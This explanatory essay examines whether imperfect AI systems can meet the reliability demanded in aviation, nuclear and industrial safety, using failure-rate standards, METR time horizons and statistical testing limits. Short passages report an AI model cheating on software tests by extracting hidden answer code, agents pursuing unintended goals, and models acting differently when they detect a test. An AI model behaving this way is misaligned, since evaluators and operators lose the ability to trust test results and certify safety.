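# Using imperfect AI where only highly reliable systems are acceptable

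## What does it mean for a system to be good enough, and when is that not enough?

Whether an AI system is good enough depends as much on its use as on the system itself. People now use AI for writing, programming, customer service and many other tasks, and in most of this work an occasional mistake does little harm because someone notices and corrects it. In a few uses, such as flying aircraft, judging a missile warning and running a nuclear reactor, one mistake can kill many people. Engineers in these fields have long worked to failure rates far lower than office work requires. Institutions may nevertheless adopt AI systems in these fields that have been proven only in ordinary work.

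Suppose a language model gets 99 of every 100 tasks right. That is good enough for an office that uses it to draft letters, because a clerk can read each draft, rewrite the bad one in every hundred and still finish in a fraction of the usual time. The same success rate is far from good enough if a power company uses the model to decide from instrument readings whether to shut down a reactor. One time in 100, the reactor would keep running when it should have stopped, and nobody could correct that mistake afterwards.

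*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, based on whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. It considers an agent (an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions) that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest. According to the paper, such an agent may be a useful assistant but may still be unacceptable where its output takes effect unchecked.

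### Reliability, capability and alignment

Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required, over a stated use, period and range of conditions. Industrial safety engineers call almost the same idea "safety integrity". The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, defines it as the probability that a safety system performs its specified functions under all the stated conditions within a stated period (IEC, 2022). Stating the use and conditions matters because nobody can infer a system's reliability on legal letters in Finnish, let alone on reactor instruments, from a figure of 99% on routine letters in English.

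Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average, whether or not it does so every time. A thermal sensor that cuts the power before an electric motor overheats, an example from IEC (2004), has almost no capability in this sense, but it can be extremely reliable at its one job. Rabanser and colleagues treat capability and reliability as independent, so a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one can be highly reliable within its limits. This is a conceptual distinction, and finding out whether the two rise together in current AI requires measurement.

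Even an accurate success rate doesn't show when a system fails or how badly. Two letter-drafting systems could both succeed 99% of the time, yet one might fail on every letter containing a table while the other fails at random. An office could keep letters with tables away from the first system, but it would have no similar way to avoid the second's failures. This is why Rabanser and colleagues split reliability into four parts: consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changes in wording or conditions, predictability of failure, and a limit on how bad the failures are.

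The failure rate is the number of failures per use, per hour or per mile, so it means little without its unit. The same is true of "nines", a shorthand in which two nines mean 99% and five nines mean 99.999%. A commenter under the forum post *AI demands unprecedented reliability* says computer servers typically have five nines, which allows about five minutes of outage a year if this refers to time in service. Another commenter gives human drivers around six nines, reasoning that they crash roughly once in 100,000 miles and meet several hazards in each mile. The same drivers have five nines if counted per mile and four if counted per ten-mile trip. None of these figures is wrong, but comparing a driver's six nines with a chatbot's two requires knowing what each figure counts.

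Alignment, meaning whether a system pursues the aims people intend, is separate from reliability. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated (its stated confidence matches how often it is right) while pursuing goals at odds with the user's intent. A system with the intended aims can also misread a gauge. Either problem can lead a system to shut off the wrong pump, which the operator counts as a failure whatever the cause. But the remedies differ, and so does the expected pattern of failures. Misreadings may be scattered, while actions that serve some other goal may cluster where they do the most damage.

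A system can also do the wrong thing consistently because its designers asked for the wrong thing. Britain's Health and Safety Executive studied 34 incidents involving industrial control systems, and according to the IEC's summary, the primary cause of 44% of them was in the specification.

### Expected harm

Severity is how much harm one failure does. With it, a rough measure of what a system will cost in failures is

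expected harm = failure rate × number of uses × severity

where the failure rate is per use and the severity is an average over failures. An organisation that lets a system make a million decisions a year at 99% reliability should expect 10,000 errors. At 99.999% it should expect 10.

How much it matters whether a system has two nines of reliability (99%) or five (99.999%) depends on the harm each error does. If each error is a bad letter that costs five dollars to correct, the errors cost $50,000 a year at two nines and $50 at five. The better system is then worth at most $49,950 a year to the office, which is right to do without it if the extra nines cost more than that. If each error kills someone, two nines mean 10,000 deaths a year, and even the ten deaths at five nines may be more than anyone would accept.

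A small number of uses does not rescue an unreliable system when the severity is large. Suppose that each reactor in a fleet of 400 needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years. That makes 40 demands a year over the whole fleet. A shutdown system that fails on 1% of demands would then fail about once every two and a half years somewhere in the fleet, and one that fails on one demand in 10,000 would do so about once in 250 years. (The numbers are invented, and real reactors have further barriers behind the first.)

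Safety engineers work backwards from the harm that people will tolerate to the required reliability, which is the failure rate below which use in that setting is acceptable. IEC gives an example in which a hazard would kill one person about every ten years if nothing intervened. A safety function that fails on about one demand in 80 cuts that risk by a factor of 80, lengthening the interval to about 800 years without making the accident any less deadly.

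Arithmetic cannot settle how much risk to tolerate. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a university text on industrial protection systems, describes risk in terms of what can go wrong, how likely it is and how severe the outcome would be. She notes that since risk cannot be zero, someone has to decide how much is acceptable, and depending on the field that may be an authority, a company or society at large.

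One weakness of the formula is that it uses averages. A system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% can have a good average score, which is why Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety measure out of their overall reliability score. Expected harm is also the same whether ten failures are spread over a year or happen in the same minute, but a hospital that can cope with one wrong prescription a month may not cope with twelve in an hour. Failures may well happen together when they have a common cause, meaning a flaw shared by several systems or several copies of one system.

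Longer tasks require each step to be more reliable. If a task has n steps that each succeed independently with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is pⁿ. At 99% per step, all the steps in a 100-step task succeed only 37% of the time. Raising that to 99% requires about 99.99% reliability on each step.

On real tasks, a system will do better than 37% if it detects and corrects its mistakes, or if its failures are concentrated in a few runs. It can do worse if an early mistake makes later steps harder. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a success rate on short tasks holds for long ones.

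### What makes a setting high-stakes

A high-stakes setting is one where a single failure can do grave, widespread or irreversible harm. Irreversibility probably matters most, because ordinary work depends heavily on correcting mistakes. An office can recall a letter, refund a payment or restore a file from a backup, so a failure there is only as serious as the time and money needed to fix it. When a failure kills someone, it can't be fixed, so the only protection is a low failure rate.

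Reach is the number of people one failure affects. A doctor who misremembers a dose harms one patient or a few, but a wrong dose in software that every hospital in a country relies on can harm thousands before anyone notices that the cases share a cause.

Noticing a fault late makes this worse, because the number of uses keeps growing in the meantime. Aviation regulators treat late detection as a problem in its own right and expect manufacturers to deal with significant latent failures, which are faults that go unnoticed until a second fault makes them matter. Lundteigen recalls that when programmable controllers began to replace simple relays in industrial safety systems in the 1980s, many engineers objected that a software fault could stay hidden for a long time, until a particular operating condition triggered it.

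Some settings also allow no second attempt. An office can start with a mediocre system and improve it as complaints come in. But the operators of a missile-warning system may face a real attack once or never, and a false alarm may leave them minutes to decide, so the system has to be reliable enough the first time it matters.

These features can occur separately. IEC's 2004 guide describes a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, where lifting the cover by 5 millimetres has to stop the blade within a second. If that fails, the operator may lose a hand, which is irreversible but limited to one person. Under the guide, the required reliability rises with the severity of the injury and with how often someone lifts the cover. In this example, the cover needs the second-lowest of four reliability levels.

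*AI demands unprecedented reliability* argues that adoption can also be irreversible, because societies come to depend on useful things and cannot easily go back when they fail, as Ireland found with the potato. The post concludes that AI should meet a stricter standard than any earlier technology, because people will rely on it for more. The premise about dependence is plausible, and it implies that the severity of a failure can grow after the decision to adopt. The conclusion is harder to use. The author admits to only guessing at what would be good enough, and engineers cannot design to a demand for more reliability than ever before unless it specifies a use, a unit of measurement and a tolerable level of harm.

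### The failure rates that established fields accept

Aviation and industrial safety use numbers to define what is good enough. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator to makers of large aircraft, limits how often a failure may occur according to its severity. A failure that slightly raises the crew's workload may occur up to about once in 1,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 100,000 hours for a failure that significantly reduces safety margins, and about once in 10 million for one that could seriously injure or kill a few people. For a catastrophic failure, which kills several people and usually destroys the aircraft, the limit is on the order of once in a billion hours.

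The last figure applies to each way in which the aircraft's systems can fail catastrophically, though people often quote it as if it covered the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness reconstructs it from an objective of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all systems together. A typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so dividing the objective among them gives a limit of one in a billion per hour for each. In words, the FAA's aim is that the failure should not happen in the entire service life of all aircraft of a type. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years accumulate 90 million hours, so a failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of happening at least once.

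The FAA also treats a calculated probability of failure as evidence that may not be sufficient on its own. With narrow exceptions, it does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer thinks that failure is. Under that rule, an AI system would be unacceptable if a single wrong output could bring down an aircraft, however rare wrong outputs were.

For industrial equipment the main reference is IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, which has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The unit depends on how often the equipment has to act. HSE, as the Health and Safety Executive calls itself, explains that engineers rate a system that acts no more than once a year by its probability of failure per demand, and one that acts more often or continuously by its dangerous failures per hour. The certification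 company Intertek (2026) reproduces the standard's own figures:

| Level | Dangerous failure per demand (acts rarely) | Dangerous failures per hour (acts often or continuously) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
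| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, but a year has 8,760 hours, so they are nearly equivalent for equipment that has to act about once a year.

Accounts of SIL 4 differ by factors of ten. Rabanser and colleagues define it as a dangerous failure probability below 1 in 100,000, without giving a unit. HSE's guidance, written when parts of the standard were still drafts, puts the lowest failure probability that can be claimed for equipment that acts rarely at one in a million. The range in the table is the most reliable because it matches IEC's own overview, which equates SIL 4 with reducing a risk by a factor of between 10,000 and 100,000, or a failure probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

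Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, is stricter about computers. According to its guidance for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), one failure in 10,000 demands is the best that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. That is at the edge of SIL 4, so a reactor operator who needs higher reliability has to get it from outside that system. Without a robust justification, ONR generally gives a system hardly any credit, limiting the claim to around three failures in ten demands.

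If the 99% model from the beginning acts only in rare emergencies and fails in one of every 100, its failure rate is at the most reliable end of SIL 1, and it would need to fail a hundred times less often to reach ONR's limit. If it runs the reactor continuously and makes one decision a second, it gets 36 decisions wrong every hour. Most of those errors might do no harm, but SIL 4 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

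A gap of that size should keep such a model out of a control room, and it probably would if everyone could see the gap and nobody gained by overlooking it. But organizations are under pressure to adopt these systems. The time a system saves is visible in the first week, while spending on safety is hard to justify because, as Lundteigen puts it, success there means that nothing bad happens. The gap is also hard to see, because a system that fails once in 100 uses and one that fails once in 100,000 will both usually get through a trial of thirty cases without a mistake.

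## How reliable are current AI systems, and does reliability rise with capability?

On the tasks where researchers have measured them, current AI agents fail far more often than safety standards allow. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do, mostly reports the length of task that an agent completes 50% or 80% of the time. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time fails once in five attempts, whereas even the lowest safety integrity level allows at most one dangerous failure in ten demands. The comparison is rough, since many failed tasks would do no harm. It is harder to say whether more capable systems are getting closer to meeting safety standards. Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, give a success rate from a single attempt at each task, which doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again on the same task or if the request were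 worded differently.

### Measuring reliability apart from success

Rabanser and colleagues tried to fill this gap by testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and people typically get over 90% of them right. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings or issuing refunds when needed. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors.

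They split each of their four dimensions of reliability into separate measures, twelve in all:

| Dimension | What they measured | How |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions and a similar cost | Ran every task five times |
| Robustness | How much of the normal success rate remains after faults, changes of format and rewording | Gave each tool call a 20% chance of a simulated fault, renamed data fields, changed date formats and wrote five paraphrases of each instruction |
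| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination (whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures) and the Brier score, which combines the two | Asked the agent after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 |
| Safety | The share of tasks without a rule violation, and the severity of violations | Had another language model check the record of each run |

The paraphrases imitate the writing of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. For models that allow it, the researchers turned off the random sampling of words, so the remaining differences between runs come from sources such as rounding errors and server load.

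Outcome consistency is the measure closest to the everyday idea of reliability. If an agent succeeds in a share pₜ of its runs at task t, its score over T tasks is

outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times and succeed in 60% of their runs. The first solves the same six tasks every time and never the other four, so it scores 1. The second solves every task three times out of five, so it scores 0.04. As with the letters containing tables, an organisation can work around only the first agent's failures.

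Five runs of a task are enough to show that an agent succeeds only about half the time, which is useful for testing current agents. But they are no better than a trial of thirty cases at distinguishing 99% reliability from 99.999%, because an agent that fails 1% of the time will still succeed on all five runs about 95% of the time.

### What improved and what did not

Success rates rose steadily on both benchmarks over the two years. Overall reliability, which is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose much less, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools may make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended questions leave more ways to go wrong.

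Outcome consistency remained low for every model, including the newest. Agents usually took similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and the cost of a run varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models knowing more ways to approach a task, which makes them vary more between runs. If they are right, some of the inconsistency results from greater capability.

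Most models coped well with timeouts and renamed fields, although the researchers say they tested only a limited range of such disruptions. Rewording caused more trouble. On GAIA, several models did markedly worse when the same question was phrased casually, perhaps because a slight misreading leads the agent to run a different web search and later steps build on the mistake. This matters in a control room, where an operator is likely to type in fragments during an emergency.

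Calibration improved most clearly, particularly in Anthropic's Claude models, but it started low, and all the agents were still severely overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. So newer models are better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but not much better at telling which tasks they got wrong. For most models on τ-bench, setting aside the agent's least confident answers worked no better than setting aside answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

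Rule violations also fell markedly, and the most capable model from each company had the best record. The remaining violations were mostly wrong charges or refunds, and severe ones were rare. This is good evidence that some parts of reliability rise with capability, though a language model judged the violations and may have missed some or flagged others wrongly.

The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. For each benchmark, the team used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), and a better one might change the results. Turning off random sampling may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use. On τ-bench, running 26 tasks five times each gives only 130 ordinary runs per model, which is enough to show that agents are inconsistent but far too few to measure failure rates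 as low as regulators require.

### How much shorter tasks get when the standard rises

METR measures reliability differently, using time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the agent completes at a given success rate. To estimate it, METR gives the agent software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve of success against length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and that both were doubling about every seven months.

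METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks both horizons as new models appear. The table also includes METR's earlier figures for three models. Those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, and those for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
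|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 0.19 |

The 50% horizon more than doubled between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, but the 80% horizon grew by only two minutes. The 50% horizon alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of how much more useful agents had become for work that has to be right most of the time. Mythos Preview then reached an 80% horizon about seven times as long as Opus 4.5's. That comparison is less exact because METR measured Mythos Preview on a newer suite of tasks, but when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 older models on the new suite, the results generally fell within the earlier margins of error.

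Newer pairs are scarce because METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. Its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Only five of the 228 tasks in the newer suite take a person 16 hours or more, so METR gives only a lower bound for Mythos Preview (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

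In June 2026, METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An automatic scorer may count such a run as a success, even though anyone who needs the work done properly would count it as a failure. The Decoder reports that the model's estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating, and that METR considers none of these figures reliable.

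Benchmark results may also overstate how well AI systems perform at work. METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check, but as Lee points out, many real tasks depend on other people or have goals that change along the way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-based forecasts with OpenAI's data on its own research work, and finds that the 80% horizon on that work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This is one commentator's reading of one company's data, but it suggests that benchmark horizons are more likely too long than too short for everyday work.

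### The half-life model

METR stops at 80%, and Kwa and colleagues say that they have too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence. Anyone who wants a 99% horizon therefore has to extrapolate. Ord proposed a simple way to do it, which is to assume that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes counted in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. If h is the half-life, the success rate on a task of length t is

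success rate = (1/2)^(t/h)

If an agent fails at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task squares its success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord reasons that a long task, like the 100-step one earlier, fails if any step fails. A constant rate would also suggest that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

Solving for t gives the horizon at any required success rate p:

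t = h × ln p / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon should thus be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon 1/69 of it, and the 99.9% horizon 1/693. Each further nine divides the horizon by about ten. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the horizon would be 14 minutes at 99%, 83 seconds at 99.9%, and less than a second at 99.999%.

The measured pairs don't fit a constant failure rate very well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 is close enough to 0.32 that Ord attributed the difference to noise, but every ratio in the table is below 0.32. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is 27 minutes, while a constant rate would make it 93 minutes. Agents fail on short tasks more often than a constant rate implies, so their 99% horizons are probably shorter than 1/69 of their 50% horizons.

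Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task:

success rate = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. The estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6. If k is 0.6, the 80% horizon should be 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is in the middle of the measured ratios. The 99% horizon would be about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, or 50 seconds for the agent with the 16-hour horizon.

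METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He therefore calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Two curves that agree where there are data can differ greatly at the success rates that high-stakes uses require, and better curve-fitting is unlikely to settle which is right.

### Whether failures come from long tasks or hard ones

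The mix of tasks can make the failure rate fall across many tasks, even if an agent does not become less likely to fail as it works through any one of them. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The failure rate is constant within every task, yet the combined results give a 50% horizon of 97 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes, close to o3's measured horizons. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. The measured pairs of horizons therefore rule out a single constant failure rate for all tasks, but each task could still have its own constant rate.

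Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve like METR's, however precisely measured, can never rule out a failure rate that rises during each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help, because they show how much of the failure comes from some tasks being harder than others. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls within a task. For five leading models on the older suite, the evidence pointed towards a rising rate, as one would expect if errors compound. This result depends on several assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. On the newer suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. A rising rate might also mean only that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

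The repeated runs also suggest that a model's failures are concentrated on particular tasks. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian (2026), who found that all of a model's runs at a METR task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if runs were independent. Zhao also describes an analysis by Merlet Echavarría (2026) of how long a task can be before an agent has only a 50% chance of completing it four times in a row. This length was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. The gap would be larger if all tasks of a given length were equally hard and runs were independent, because four successes in a row would then require 84% reliability on each run, and even the 80% horizons are at least four times shorter than the 50% horizons.

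This is probably compatible with the low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found, because METR's suite deliberately mixes tasks that are easy for a model with tasks beyond its reach, and repeated runs tend to agree at both extremes. Users would still benefit if failures mostly belonged to particular tasks, but they would have to identify those tasks in advance, and the time a task takes a human is a poor guide. Zhao reports that in an analysis by Moss (2026), accounting for differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length shifts the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. The agents' own confidence is not much help either, because most of them were poor at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

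### Would enough capability make systems reliable?

One could argue that researchers need not measure reliability separately because it will rise with capability. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always stating full confidence. METR's figures give this argument some support, since newer models fail less often on tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing a task of 2 hours 17 minutes, while Mythos Preview completes tasks of over three hours 80% of the time.

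Rabanser and colleagues answer this objection in an appendix. They agree that it holds at 100% accuracy but say that current models are far from that on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below 100%, two models with the same accuracy can differ in whether they fail on a known set of tasks or at random, and in how much a change of wording hurts their performance.

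The point about harder benchmarks is less convincing for high-stakes uses. Deciding whether to shut down a reactor does not become harder each year because AI has improved, so a system could in principle become reliable enough at a fixed task like this. On Ord's constant-rate model, each extra nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes about two years if horizons double every seven months, or a little over one year if they now double every four. With the Weibull curve and a k of 0.6, each nine takes more than three years at the slower pace and almost two at the faster. Going from two nines to five would then take from three to about ten years.

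Even the longer estimate assumes that the remaining failures will become rarer as horizons grow, but some may not. A model may misread a casual phrase or pass a test by exploiting a bug, and neither problem obviously goes away when it can handle longer tasks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines failure to include such cases. It counts a correct answer as a failure if it rests on invalid reasoning or was reached through an unauthorised action, and it counts a system as successful if it recognises that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person. By this definition, GPT-5.6 Sol may be less reliable than some weaker models, despite being among the most capable that METR had tested.

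## Why can a trial not tell an adequate system from an excellent one?

Before a power company lets a model decide when to shut down a reactor, it will probably run a trial. Suppose it gives the model 100 sets of instrument readings and the model gets all of them right. A model with two nines of reliability (99%) has a 37% chance of doing this, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 0.37. A model with five nines (99.999%) has a 99.9% chance. A perfect score is therefore less than three times as likely from the better model. If the company initially thought it was equally likely to have either model, it should now be about 73% sure that it has the better one.

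A single mistake would have given the company much stronger evidence than a clean run. The two-nines model makes exactly one mistake in 37% of trials and the five-nines model in only 0.1%, so that result is about 370 times as likely with the worse model. A trial also exposes a very poor model quickly, because one that is wrong 10% of the time has less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of a clean run. Small trials are good at rejecting bad systems, but the systems that pass can still differ a thousandfold in how often they fail.

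### How many clean cases are enough

Statisticians have a shortcut for reading a clean trial, which they call the rule of three. If a system fails with probability p in each case and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean trial is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

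p ≈ 3/n

This is a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true failure rate were any higher, a clean run this long would happen less than 5% of the time. After 100 clean cases the bound is 3%, so the power company cannot be confident that its model is at least 99% reliable.

| Reliability | Chance of a clean 100-case trial | Clean cases needed to show it with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 300 |
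| 99.9% | 90% | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 30,000 |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 300,000 |

To show that the model fails at most once in 100,000 emergencies, the company needs about 300,000 cases without a failure. The hypothetical fleet of 400 reactors has a total of 40 emergency shutdowns a year, so collecting that many cases would take 7,500 years.

Even 300,000 cases are enough only if the model handles all of them correctly. If one case goes wrong, the company needs about 474,000 cases in total to support the same claim. A model that only just meets the requirement has a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 cases without a failure, and one ten times better than required has a 74% chance. The company cannot reach 300,000 by running 1,000 emergencies 300 times each, because repeated runs of the same task are not independent cases. They tend to have the same outcome, as they did in METR's data.

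Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In general form, the number of failure-free miles needed to show a reliability R per mile with confidence C is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so this would take 12.5 years.

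Showing that the cars are safer takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% below the human one, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. If it were 5% below, the test would need 215 billion miles. Human driving also changes in the meantime. The American death rate, for example, was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

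A larger fleet shortens the wait. A fleet of 2,000 cars would drive 275 million miles in less than eight months. But the manufacturer would have to put all of them on public roads before knowing whether they were as safe as human drivers, so the deployment itself would produce much of the evidence meant to justify it.

### Software that must almost never fail

Safety engineers had reached similar conclusions about ordinary software decades earlier. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that nobody could confirm by testing that a program was reliable enough to control an aircraft. Their example was a requirement of at most a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. To measure that rate, a tester must wait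 for at least one failure, which would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the program and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

They also considered whether testers could save time by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Using data from six experimental programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed for each program to meet the requirement would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The exact figures mean little because they assume the trend continues far beyond the observed data. But the problem is general, because testers find the most frequent bugs first, so each remaining bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less.

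*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) found the same pattern in records from a military-style command and control system. By the 40th failure, testers had run the system for 22 times its estimated average time between failures, and by the 130th, for 70 times. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

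Their main argument concerns what an observer should expect after a clean run. Suppose the observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their way of representing ignorance, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and only about a 10% chance of lasting a full year. The observer would need to have already watched it run for a billion hours without a failure to give it even odds of lasting a billion more. Representing the observer's ignorance differently would change the numbers somewhat, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that this cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

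Neither paper implies that highly reliable software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in 1990. The difficulty is knowing which programs are that reliable before they have been in use for years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, yet another part of the standard states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

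Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and complained that readers had wrongly credited them with setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. They also found that requirements had become stricter than the evidence could support. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail on no more than one demand in a billion. This was a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B, a British reactor designed about twenty years earlier.

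### What makes AI harder to test

All these calculations assume that the cases in the trial resemble the cases the system will later handle. An office that tests a letter-drafting model in spring may see no letters with tables, while a third of its letters at the end of the financial year contain them. If the model fails on every table, its failure rate will rise from zero to 33% even though the model has not changed.

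Engineers in other fields can often allow for such differences with a safety margin. A bridge that has held ten tonnes will hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this reasoning doesn't work for software, because software fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than when a measurable load gets too high. Language models seem to share this weakness, since several did much worse on reworded questions in Rabanser and colleagues' tests. A trial that uses tidy prose may therefore be a poor test of how a model handles hurried messages.

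Updates also weaken the evidence from earlier trials. Littlewood and Strigini argue that after a repair to safety-critical software, engineers can only regain confidence by running it for a long time without a failure, because there is no limit to how much a bad repair can reduce its reliability. A repair to conventional software often changes a few lines, whereas retraining a language model can alter its behaviour on any input. Past results are still some evidence if the new model is similar to the old one, but nobody has an agreed way to measure that similarity, so a cautious company would start counting test cases from zero again. Under the Pentagon's 30-day rule for fielding new models, a tester who wanted 300,000 cases would have to run and check 10,000 a day.

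The model's surroundings also change. Rabanser and colleagues note that organisations move databases, change data formats and update the tools an agent uses. They recommend repeating tests over time, because an agent's reliability can decline even when nobody has changed the agent.

Some models can also detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. A language model could learn a similar habit in training without anyone intending it. If a model takes more care when it detects a test, 300,000 clean cases show only how it performs in tests, and another 300,000 of the same kind would not show how it performs in ordinary work. Testers can disguise their cases as ordinary work, but it is hard to confirm that the model did not notice. Cheating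 of the kind METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol can also inflate the count of clean cases.

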